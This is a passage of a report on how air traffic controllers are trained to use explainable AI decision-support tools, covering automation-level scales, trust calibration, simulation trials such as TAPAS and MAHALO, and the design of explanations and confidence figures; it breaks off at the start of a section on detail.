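# Training and human factors for controllers who use explainable AI decision-support tools

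## Background: controllers, decision-support tools and levels of automation

Controllers are trained people who direct a running operation, such as the movement of aircraft through a block of airspace or the load on a power grid. Many of them use decision-support tools, which are software that detects a problem, recommends an action or carries one out while a person remains responsible for the operation. When engineers build such a tool with machine learning, its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, so a controller often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI refers to methods of supplying that reason. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA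 uses "explanation" for the information itself.

Even a good explanation does not help a controller who has no time to read it or who draws the wrong conclusion from it. These are problems for training and for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures.

### What an en-route controller does

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports, mostly in the cruise. A controller, or often a pair, looks after one sector of airspace, watches the traffic on a radar display and gives pilots instructions by radio or data link. Any two aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may fly directly over another if there are 1,000 feet between them.

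A conflict is a predicted breach of that rule. Controllers look for conflicts several minutes ahead and resolve them by instructing aircraft to make small changes, such as a turn or a change of level. Any fix uses airspace and can create a new conflict with a third aircraft, so two competent controllers may solve the same problem differently.

This report uses one invented example from here on. Aircraft A and aircraft B are at the same level on crossing tracks, and in eight minutes they are predicted to pass 3 miles apart, 2 miles less than the required minimum. The tool displays an advisory (a single recommendation) to turn aircraft A right by 15 degrees, which would increase the predicted distance at the closest point to 6.5 miles. The controller could accept the advisory, turn B instead, climb one of the two, or wait a minute to see whether the prediction holds, since a small error in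 the forecast wind can change a distance predicted eight minutes ahead.

### Three scales of automation

What the controller needs to know about the tool depends heavily on how much of this work the tool does. Three scales are commonly used to describe the tool's share of the work, and they measure slightly different things.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the oldest of them in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided the work into four functions, modelled on the stages of human information processing. Information acquisition is sensing and registering data. Information analysis is working out what the data imply, which in the example means projecting two tracks forward. Decision-making is choosing among alternatives, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. Each function has its own level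 of automation, from low to high. For decisions and actions they set out ten levels: at level 4 the computer suggests one alternative, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The 15-degree advisory is at level 4, but the same tool may be almost fully automatic in its analysis, which is why each function is rated separately.

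Planners in Europe use the levels of automation in the *European ATM Master Plan*, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management (ATM). The current edition is by the SESAR Joint Undertaking (2025), the public-private partnership that runs the research. The levels go from 0 to 5, and the 2020 edition described them using the same four functions. Level 0 supports gathering and analysing information. Level 1 adds support for choosing an action, and level 2 adds support for carrying it out, though a human still initiates every action. The automation can initiate some actions at level 3 and most actions at level 4, and at level 5 there is no human operator.

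EASA's scale, which covers only systems that contain machine learning, also starts from the four functions but separates the higher levels by authority. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. At levels 1A and 1B, the tool informs or advises, and the person decides. At 2A, the division of tasks is fixed beforehand, and the tool can decide and act, but the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the tool makes some decisions with relative independence, and the person and the tool can reallocate tasks as the situation changes. At 3A, the person intervenes only when an alert calls for it, and at 3B, no person is there to intervene.

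The table follows the running example as the tool gains authority. The rows line up only roughly.

| What the tool does about aircraft A and B | Function (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) | Master Plan level | EASA level | Controller's authority (EASA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines radar and flight-plan data into one picture of both aircraft | Information acquisition | 0 | 1A | Full |
| Predicts that they will pass 3 miles apart in eight minutes, and highlights them | Information analysis | 0 | 1A | Full |
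| Advises the 15-degree right turn; the controller decides and instructs the pilot | Decision-making | 1 | 1B | Full |
| Sends the turn to aircraft A by data link once the controller has accepted it | Action implementation | 2 | 2A | Full |
| Chooses the turn and sends it; the controller can check the decision and stop the action | Decision-making and action implementation | 3 | 2A | Full |
| Resolves this conflict while the controller handles others, and the two re-divide the work as traffic changes | Decision-making and action implementation | 3 | 2B | Partial |
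| Resolves all conflicts within set conditions, and alerts the controller when it cannot | All four | 4 | 3A | Limited, upon alerting |
| Resolves all conflicts with no controller involved | All four | 5 | 3B | Not applicable |

The border between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than it appears in the table. In its overview, EASA says the end user (its term for the controller or pilot) implements every action at Level 1. A later note allows some automatic implementation at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification, but another passage places the automatic implementation of a human decision at 2A. An advisory that the controller accepts with one click, and that then goes straight to the aircraft, could arguably be 1B or 2A. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level.

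An EASA level is a fixed label for the most a system can do, whereas an automation level in the ordinary sense can change during a shift. Under the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the Master Plan, level 4 would apply only inside a predefined scope, with a return to lower levels outside it. A controller might therefore supervise a tool at Master Plan level 4 in the morning and work with it at level 1 after the weather turns, while its EASA level stays the same. The EASA label is useful for deciding what evidence a regulator should ask for, but controllers can't use it to see what the tool is doing at a given moment, so the display and training have to be designed to cover that.

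EASA has since added to both ends of its scale. The version EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September includes a Level 0, for automated information work with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decisions. The detailed guidance for Level 3 is more recent, and EASA (2026) released it for consultation in June as part of a proposed third issue of its concept paper.

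### Trusting, agreeing and understanding

Most of the field uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. For a controller, this means awareness of the traffic. The controller in the example sees A and B, recognises that they are in conflict, and predicts where all the aircraft will be after the turn. EASA uses the term only for people and uses "situation representation" for AI systems.

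A mental model here is the controller's picture of how the tool works, which the controller uses to predict what it will do and where it will fail. For example, if the tool assumes that every aircraft will hold its present level, a controller who knows this will expect it to miss a conflict with an aircraft that is about to climb. A controller with excellent situation awareness but a poor mental model will handle the traffic well until the tool does something unexpected.

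Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability in each case. Over-reliance is accepting the tool's wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. Overall acceptance rates are a poor measure of either. Suppose a tool is right in 95 advisories out of 100. A controller who accepts all 100 makes 95 good decisions but also accepts all five wrong advisories. A controller who rejects five at random has an acceptance rate that matches the tool's accuracy, but will on average reject nearly five right advisories and accept nearly five wrong ones.

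People often treat trusting a tool, agreeing with it and understanding it as one thing. The running example pulls them apart with a little more detail, also invented. A line of thunderstorms lies to the left of aircraft A, and the tool has no weather data. It recommends the right turn because that takes A behind B with the least extra distance. Three controllers see the advisory:

- Ines accepts it because the tool has been right all week. She trusts it.
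- Paul had already settled on a right turn, to keep A away from the storms. The advisory matches his own solution (researchers call this match conformance), so he accepts it, and he assumes that the tool was avoiding the storms too. He agrees with it.
- Mara accepts it as well, knowing that the tool works from geometry alone and having checked the weather herself. She understands it.

The three clicks look identical in the log. The next day the same two tracks cross again, but the storms lie to the right, and the tool again recommends a right turn. Ines accepts. Paul may well accept too, because he believes the tool has allowed for the weather and may have information he lacks. Mara turns B instead. She still trusts the tool on geometry, but she never trusted it on weather. Agreement is the easiest of the three to mistake for understanding, because a controller who gets the expected answer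 has little reason to ask how the tool reached it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem grows as tools improve, even though a tool that is nearly always right leaves the controller fewer errors to catch. Human-factors researchers still cite the paper often.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are likely to include the hardest cases. The operator also gets two new duties, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

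People perform both duties poorly, for reasons that were already well known in 1983. They cannot monitor a display effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens on it. If the computer is used because it decides faster or weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which an operator who has not been controlling it needs time to build. The failure that calls for a takeover is usually an abnormal situation, so the operator has to be more skilled than usual after having had little practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

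Bainbridge based her argument on research on industrial plants with much simpler automation, and she did not measure how large the effect is or at what level of automation it begins. Her argument applies less strongly at EASA's level 1B, where the controller still makes every decision about aircraft A and B, but if the tool finds every conflict first, the controller gets less practice at finding them. By level 3A, the controller's job consists almost entirely of the two duties that Bainbridge thought people do worst.

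### Where the tools stand in service

Controllers have used short-term conflict alerts for decades, and programs that detect conflicts further ahead for many years, mostly based on fixed rules and trajectory calculations. The industry is adopting machine learning later and more cautiously. EASA says AI is moving from research into practical aviation use, and lists assistance to air traffic controllers among the applications the industry is already exploring. For now, its 2024 guidance rules out machine-learning components at the most critical software assurance levels. The SESAR Joint Undertaking still has an ambitious long-term plan for European ATM to operate at automation level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045.

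The largest recent deployment is in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 to supply software called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (FAA, 2026), describes a system that coordinates schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart to prevent congestion. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency switched SMART on around Washington, D.C., on 21 September and announced on 10 November that it would extend it to all 22 en-route centres. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FAA specialists analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre. The command centre passes these to individual facilities, where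 local managers decide whether to act on them.

SMART would therefore never produce the 15-degree turn, but it might have changed aircraft A's route or departure time before A left the gate. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that leaves controllers responsible for separation. The FAA does not use EASA's scale, but a tool that recommends while people decide would sit at about 1B. With SMART, the people deciding are mostly traffic managers, not the controllers who talk to the aircraft.

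The FAA announced the national expansion of SMART in November, 50 days after the launch. By the agency's count, the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is a modest total, fewer than four flights a day. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight, including what a planned 90-day evaluation would cover. Ryan notes that the November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

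## Working out what the controller must understand at each level of automation

Controllers can't learn everything that a tool's engineers know about it, and most of that knowledge would not help them at a radar display. Someone has to decide what they do need. EASA gives this job to the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for the tool. Under its 2024 guidance, the applicant should work out the need for explanation separately for each output that bears on the user's task. A practical way to do this has four steps:

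1. List every output that reaches the controller, including warnings about the tool's own state. The absence of an alert belongs on the list too, because controllers treat it as permission to look elsewhere.
2. Next to each output, write the decision it feeds.
3. Write down who makes that decision and who carries it out.
4. State what the controller must know to do their part, by when, and where the knowledge will come from.

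In the running example at EASA's level 1B, the controller uses the 15-degree advisory to decide whether to turn aircraft A, then instructs the pilot. To decide, the controller must know how close A and B will pass if nobody acts, how much time remains, whether the turn would bring A near a third aircraft, and that the tool has no weather data. The controller does not need to know how many layers the tool's neural network has. A useful test is whether the controller would act differently if the fact were different. EASA applies much the same test to explanations, which it considers relevant if the recipient can use them to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate.

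Now suppose the tool sends the turn itself unless the controller stops it. The outputs barely change, but the controller now has to decide by a deadline whether to intervene. The analyst therefore has to repeat steps 3 and 4 for each level of automation at which the tool can run.

Some tools change their level of automation during a shift. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called CODA with three modes. In the lowest it monitors and informs, in the middle it recommends and waits for confirmation, and in the highest it starts a task and notifies the controller, who can veto it. CODA switches modes according to traffic, task load and an estimate of the controller's readiness. By design, the controller remains responsible for preventing collisions, and CODA can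 take over only non-critical support tasks. A controller using such a tool also has to know, at every moment, who is responsible for each task and what could change that. The paper covers CODA's design and the workshops behind it, but does not measure whether controllers using it keep track of this.

### Task analysis and interviews

Task analysis breaks a job into goals and steps, and records the information, decision and time limit at each step. An analyst usually watches controllers at work and then talks through recorded traffic with them. For a conflict, the steps would be to detect it, judge how serious it is, choose a solution, instruct the pilot, check that the aircraft complies and put it back on its route. The tool might supply an output or take over at each of these steps.

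Researchers interviewed eight air traffic controllers about 11 possible goals for an explanation. All eight needed one when writing a report, and seven when communicating a decision to a supervisor. Six had a strong need for one when learning from the tool or telling similar cases apart. Controllers mostly write reports and talk to supervisors after the traffic has gone. They were also less likely to need an explanation when the advisory matched their own assessment. Paul, in the earlier example, was in that situation when he wrongly assumed that the tool had allowed for the storms, so a list based only on controllers' requests would probably have left out the fact he needed.

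Controllers cannot name limits they have never encountered, so developers have to describe the traffic in the training data, the assumptions behind each prediction, and the conditions for which they never tested the tool. To combine this with what controllers know, a developer can read out each operating limit and a controller can describe how it would look on the radar display. EASA's September 2026 conference paper suggests similar questions for regulators, including what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

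Veyrié and colleagues held their workshops early and used them to set the limits of delegation, decide when modes would change and choose the explanations. Most of these choices are hard to change by the time of a final acceptance trial.

### What EASA expects at each level

A table in EASA's 2024 guidance shows how much explanation the agency expects a user to need at each of its levels. These are a regulator's expectations, written before most of the systems they describe existed.

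At level 1A, EASA expects no change from existing systems. Its air traffic example is a conflict probe that uses AI to analyse climb profiles. EASA considers existing rules for interface design sufficient, but they cover pilots better than controllers. Aircraft certification rules address the usability of the flight deck, whereas EASA acknowledges that the European regulation on air traffic management has no human-factors requirements for equipment design. It refers instead to assessment methods from SESAR and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. Controllers still have things to learn about a level 1A tool, such as whether it assumes that aircraft will hold their present level.

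EASA sees a need for specific explanations from level 1B upward. At 1B, they should help the user turn the tool's output into a decision, which still takes human judgement. At 2A, where the tool follows a fixed division of tasks, EASA expects feedback on what the tool has decided or done. At 2B, the user and the tool share a goal and may revise the plan together, so the user needs explanations good enough for negotiating with the tool. EASA warns at both 2A and 2B that detail takes mental effort to process.

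A user at level 3A does not monitor the tool continuously but must be able to override it. EASA requires the "appropriate level of explanation or information" to make this possible, and leaves the applicant to determine what that is. For a controller, it would have to include what the tool has already transmitted to the pilots, what it was about to do, and why it can no longer handle the situation. At level 3B there is no end user, so no operational explanation is needed, although engineers and accident investigators still need records.

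Some of this understanding can come from training instead of the screen. EASA counts knowledge gained in training as "latent explainability", because a user who knows how the tool works can often figure out the reason for an output without help. Mara did this when she recognised that the advisory came from geometry alone.

The proposed third issue of the guidance, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, adds detail on Level 3 and widens the scope to reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, the draft distinguishes remote oversight, the alert-driven role of level 3A, from delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring. If EASA keeps this distinction, the alert will be the most important output to analyse under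 remote oversight, because the controller may know little else about the situation when it arrives. Under delegated oversight, the need for understanding shifts from the controller to the people who build and approve the monitoring system.

### What controllers asked for in the TAPAS trials

The European research project TAPAS tested two AI tools at levels 1, 2 and 3 of the Master Plan scale. It began much as the four steps above suggest. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists among the project's outputs a plan for dividing functions between people and machine and a set of transparency requirements for each level. The trials that followed were real-time simulations with operational staff from ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic services. Valle, Lema and colleagues report them in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

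One tool was for flow management, which is planned a day ahead. It looked for hotspots, where expected traffic exceeded 110% of a sector's capacity, and removed them by delaying flights on the ground or capping their altitude. The developers used reinforcement learning and treated each flight as an agent that could add up to 10 minutes to its own delay at every step of the calculation. A separate decision tree imitated the agents' choices and supplied arguments for each choice and for its alternative.

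The other tool, built for the controller who instructs the aircraft, projected flights 10 minutes ahead to detect conflicts and proposed turns or changes of level, speed or route to resolve them. The developers gave it no separate explanation component because they judged that a controller would have little time to read explanations and that the conflict and solution would be clear enough without them. Instead, the display showed the aircraft involved, the timing, the separation rule at stake, a severity score and a ranked list of solutions.

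Each exercise lasted three days. In the flow exercise, staff spent the first day learning the tools and the other two doing runs at the three levels. The researchers watched over their shoulders, gave them questionnaires on situation awareness, automation and workload, and debriefed them.

The flow managers found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They would not have consulted the step-by-step record of the calculation during operations, though they thought it would probably be useful for training and certification. They asked for the effect on each sector and summary figures such as the number of flights affected. At Master Plan level 2, one proposal could cover several hotspots and they had to accept or reject it as a whole, a problem that better explanations would not have solved. They considered level 3 feasible without much explanation if the tool worked well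 and treated airlines fairly. They already rely on a Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays automatically and whose workings they cannot see.

Controllers in the conflict exercise wanted even less information. Most would have kept only the aircraft identities, the time to the conflict, the predicted separation, the best solution and the point where the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They preferred to see one solution, with others on request. Most said that extra information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they had so little time during conflicts and could draw on their own experience. Across the two exercises, users valued explanations in training but rarely went back to them once they understood the tool's approach.

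The participants accepted levels 1 and 2 for conflict work but were divided about level 3. They worried, as Bainbridge had, that controllers who only monitor would gradually lose the skill to take over. The researchers also tested level 3 with a malfunctioning tool. In every run the controller noticed, took over and solved the remaining conflicts, as Valle and colleagues expected of well-trained controllers. The runs could not show whether monitoring erodes skill, because these participants had been controlling traffic themselves in their normal jobs. A fair test would need people who had spent months mostly monitoring.

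EASA expects the need for explanation to continue as the tool gains authority, but the flow managers wanted little explanation at the highest level of automation they tried. The disagreement is partly about when explanations should be given. EASA accepts that real-time explanations may be no use in an urgent situation, and it counts training as a source of explanations. Cordero, a member of the TAPAS team, concluded in a later presentation that trust matters more to operators than explanations do, but that explanations have to build that trust beforehand, mainly in certification and training.

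The trials are weak evidence for leaving explanations out of live conflict work altogether. Valle and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and all were experts from one country. The conflict exercise never compared a display with explanations to one without them, so the controllers were judging explanations they had not used. Questionnaires and debriefings record what people believe they understand, and a controller can sincerely call the display sufficient but still be unable to predict when the tool will fail. Controllers who disagreed with a solution also tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. That could be sensible flexibility or the start of over-reliance, and the methods could not distinguish the two. The researchers recommend more extensive measures of human performance.

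### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the worry about level 3 the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve results while the tool works and worsen them when it fails. The degree of automation combines how far the tool extends through the four functions and how much it does within each.

The main support for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of its four authors, including Wickens and Onnasch, also co-wrote *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Degree of automation correlated at +0.51 with routine performance and −0.29 with situation awareness. Its correlation with performance after the tool broke down and people had to work manually was −0.34,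 based on nine studies. These figures measure how consistently performance and awareness rose or fell as automation increased, not how much.

The pattern was much stronger in six studies that compared tools on either side of the boundary between analysing information and helping to select an action. In these studies, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although not all six measured both. In the running example, this boundary lies between highlighting the conflict and advising the turn, roughly between EASA's levels 1A and 1B. The TAPAS controllers placed the danger two steps higher, at the point where they would stop acting. If the meta-analysis applies to them, some of the danger begins with the first advisory, because a controller who receives a solution no longer has to work one out.

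Researchers dispute whether the predicted trade-offs of greater automation apply to controllers. Most of the experiments used students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether such data could guide the design of complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automated support. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

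Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computerised procedure tool kept working throughout. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare it with performance during failures. Its measure of situation awareness showed whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, but not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it might have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Even so, Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and called the question open.

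The objection about the valve matters most for air traffic control. A valve that sticks while the procedure tool works is like an aircraft that fails to turn while the conflict tool correctly displays the problem. More automation might well help in that case. The nuclear study did not include the harder case, in which the advisory itself is wrong. The meta-analysis comes closer, but it mainly covers novices and tools that broke down completely, which is easier to notice than one plausible but wrong turn. Neither source justifies a precise forecast for experienced controllers. The cautious course is to assume that the risk is real from the first level at which the tool gives advisories, and to require controllers to know the tool's limits from that level up.

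Later work has not resolved the dispute. Skraaning and Jamieson published a taxonomy of automation failures in 2024 that could help researchers avoid comparing unlike cases. A commentator found that some of its definitions overlap, and recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour the absence of an effect. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a facility for further experiments. Johnson (2025) still cites the meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs", without mentioning the dispute.

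### The running example at three levels

The table applies the four steps to aircraft A and B, with a few more invented details. At 2A, the tool displays the turn for 30 seconds before sending it, and the controller can stop it. At 3A, the tool runs the sector until pilots start leaving their planned routes to avoid storms, a situation outside its operating limits. It then alerts the controller five minutes before A and B would be closest.

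Each level of automation adds to what the controller had to understand at the level before. A controller at 3A, for example, still has to know that the tool has no weather data, because the alert might fail. The display supplies information that changes from minute to minute. Training has to cover anything the controller must recognise faster than they could read it, and procedures set out in advance who does what.

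| EASA level and the controller's part | What the controller must know | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1B:** decides and instructs the pilot | A and B will pass 3 miles apart in eight minutes; the turn would make it 6.5 | Before accepting | Display |
| | Whether the turn brings A near a third aircraft or a storm | Before accepting | Radar and weather displays, with a procedure that requires the check |
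| | The tool has no weather data and assumes that aircraft hold their present level | Before first live use | Training |
| **2A:** can stop the tool's action | Which turn the tool will send, to which aircraft, and the seconds left to stop it | At the start of the 30 seconds | Display |
| | Which conflicts the tool handles and which remain with the controller | At the start of the shift | Procedure |
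| | What a turn worth stopping looks like, such as one towards a storm | Before first live use, well enough to spot it within 30 seconds | Training |
| **3A:** takes over after an alert | Which operating limit the traffic has passed, and which conflicts are unresolved | At the alert | Display |
| | What the tool has already instructed A and B to do, and whether the pilots have complied | Before giving the first instruction | Display |
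| | Whether the tool stops sending instructions once the controller takes over | Before the shift | Procedure |
| | How to separate A and B, and the traffic around them, without the tool | Before first live use, and kept up for as long as the tool is in service | Training |

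## Designing the explanation: content, detail, timing and validity

Once an analyst has worked out what a controller must learn from the display, someone has to design the explanation that conveys it. EASA's 2024 guidance sets eight objectives for this, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-17, which cover which outputs need an explanation, what it contains, how detailed it is, when it appears and whether it is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet six of them, but leaves the method to the applicant for EXP-10 (which outputs need an explanation) and EXP-17 (validity).

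The list of outputs from the four-step analysis is a reasonable start on EXP-10. A designer might want to shorten it by explaining only advisories that differ from the controller's own plan. The interviews described earlier from *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) partly support this, but Paul's case shows the risk. The explanation of a matching advisory can be short, but it should still show what the tool left out.

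### What the explanation contains

Explanations should have a clear and unambiguous form (EXP-11) and relevant content (EXP-12). EASA gives six examples of relevant content: the goal of the action, the assumptions and context behind the tool's training, its usual way of reasoning, the parts of the situation it took into account, any trade-off it made, and the sources of its data. For the 15-degree turn, the goal is to keep A and B at least 5 miles apart, the trade-off is to add as little distance as possible, and the sources are radar and flight plans. No controller has time to read all six for every conflict, so the designer has to choose which ones to show.

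Many researchers choose what to show using a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, which has three levels of transparency to match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows what the tool is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 shows its reasoning, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. In the example, these would be the turn itself, that it takes A behind B by the shortest route, and the predicted 6.5 miles. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used this model. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, criticise the model for leaving out the tool's internal process, which users may want to see when the tool fails or surprises them.

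Ecological interface design bases the display on the limits of the work rather than on the tool. Physics and the separation rules limit both the controller and the tool, so the display shows those limits and lets the controller work out which actions fit within them. Zou and Borst give the example of a drone's remaining energy. A display could show it as a battery symbol, or as the area the drone can still reach, where the operator can see directly whether a new route is possible.

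Explanations of conflicts usually take the form of a solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) report in *Solution space path planning* that the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced a display based on this idea in 2024. They add that such displays support controllers well but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, because controllers still have to choose a solution and may not choose the best one.

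A third approach explains the software model itself. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how strongly each input influenced an output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes how they can rank factors such as an aircraft's speed, altitude and position. Engineers can use these rankings to check whether the tool relies heavily on an irrelevant input. The rankings are less useful to a controller, who can't tell whether a turn is safe from knowing that closing speed contributed 40% to the advisory.

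According to *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), users mainly need explanations in terms of their profession, while developers need information about the data and the model. Zou and Borst surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts on 20 possible pieces of information for managing drone traffic near airports. In normal operations, they generally preferred information about the traffic to information about the algorithm. They considered transparency most important when the automation failed.

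Information about the traffic can also expose a fault in the tool, even to controllers who don't know its code. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two software agents run a simulated sector while the display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent had marked an aircraft as a catch-up risk. The controllers saw that the closing speed was only 12 knots, "basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious.

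Contrastive explanations show why the tool advised one turn rather than another. For aircraft A, the reason might be that a left turn would have to be much larger. The tool rarely has data on which alternative the controller has in mind, so the display can compare the advisory with the most likely alternative, or let the controller try one and see the result. Trying alternatives only works if the result appears immediately. Zou and colleagues developed a path planner for this purpose, and its fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a route through a Dutch sector.

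### Three versions of the same advisory

The table shows the 15-degree turn with progressively more explanation. The angles in the diagram are invented, based on the assumption that the closest distance between A and B changes by the same amount for each degree of turn.

| Version | What the controller sees | What this makes easy to check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vector | A line from aircraft A, 15 degrees to the right of its present heading | Whether the turn points A at other traffic | How close A and B will pass, and why A should turn right |
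| Diagram | The same line, with every heading from 34 degrees left to 9 degrees right in red, because it would bring A within 5 miles of B | That 10 degrees right would be enough, and that a left turn would have to be more than three times as large | That the tool has no weather data |
| Diagram with text | The same diagram, and: "A passes 6.5 miles behind B. Weather not considered." | Whether the margin is suitable, and whether the controller needs to check the weather | How far an error in the forecast wind could change the 6.5 miles |

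The diagram is the most informative of these for its size, but it can mislead because it shows only the limits that someone has built into it. On the day when the storms lie to the right, the headings towards them look as free as any others. Paul might notice that the diagram ignores the storms and realise that the tool does too. Ines might take the absence of red as confirmation that the turn is safe, so the line of text is there for her.

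In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested nearly the same three displays as part of a European project called MAHALO. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analysed 32 after finding errors in the data from two. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine work and recommended a turn for each conflict.

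The researchers varied how closely the advisory conformed to the controller's own habits. Each advisory came from a model of that controller's earlier solutions, a model of the whole group's solutions, or an optimiser that used neither. They crossed these three degrees of conformance with the three displays, and each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, for 18 runs. Controllers could accept or change the advisory, and in Sweden they could also reject it. They then rated how far they agreed with it, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

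The researchers had expected better responses with more transparent displays, but they found no significant main effect of transparency on any measure, and responses tended to be worse with more transparency. In one Italian scenario, agreement with the group's advisories rose as the display showed more, while agreement with the personal and optimised advisories fell.

Westin and colleagues think this happened because the fuller displays showed the tool's target separation, so controllers could compare it with the margin they liked to keep. They split the controllers by how close their usual margin was to that target. With more information, those with a similar margin generally responded as well as before or better, and those with a different margin responded less well. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive. Of the 84 possible comparisons between the groups (across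 seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two countries), the researchers list 11 as significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

Conformance mattered more than transparency, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimiser than with the model of their own habits, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed more with the model of their own habits. These personal models were also rough, because the researchers had too little data to train them. They instead built the models by hand from each controller's repeated solutions, but most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time.

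Acceptance is a poor test of an explanation, so MAHALO does not show that transparency fails, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. A controller who changes a turn after seeing a margin they dislike has made good use of the display. The trial also had no condition with deliberately wrong advisories, so it could not show whether the diagram or the text would help controllers catch one. It measured understanding by controllers' own ratings, which can be high even when they have misunderstood.

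### Confidence figures

A designer can also display how likely the advisory is to be right. This figure is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten advisories marked 90% turn out to be right. To check this, the developer groups advisories from test traffic by the figure displayed and counts how many in each group were right. If only 150 of 200 advisories marked 90% are right, the true rate is 75% and the displayed figure is too high. This check first requires a definition of "right", which for the 15-degree turn could be that A and B stay at least 5 miles apart without a further instruction.

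A tool can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the conditions that matter most. Suppose it gives 100 advisories a confidence of 90%, and 90 of them are right. Eighty came in clear weather, and 78 of those were right. The other 20 came with storms nearby, and only 12 were right. The 90% figure is correct on average, but near storms it should have been 60%. The developer therefore has to check calibration separately for each condition that controllers would treat differently.

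A confidence figure has to vary with the actual risk as well as be calibrated. If a tool is right nine times in ten and marks every advisory 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the controller can't use the figure to tell which advisories deserve a second look. MAHALO did not test confidence figures. Experiments on Chen's model often add uncertainty information and projections to the display at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the uncertainty information.

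### How much detail

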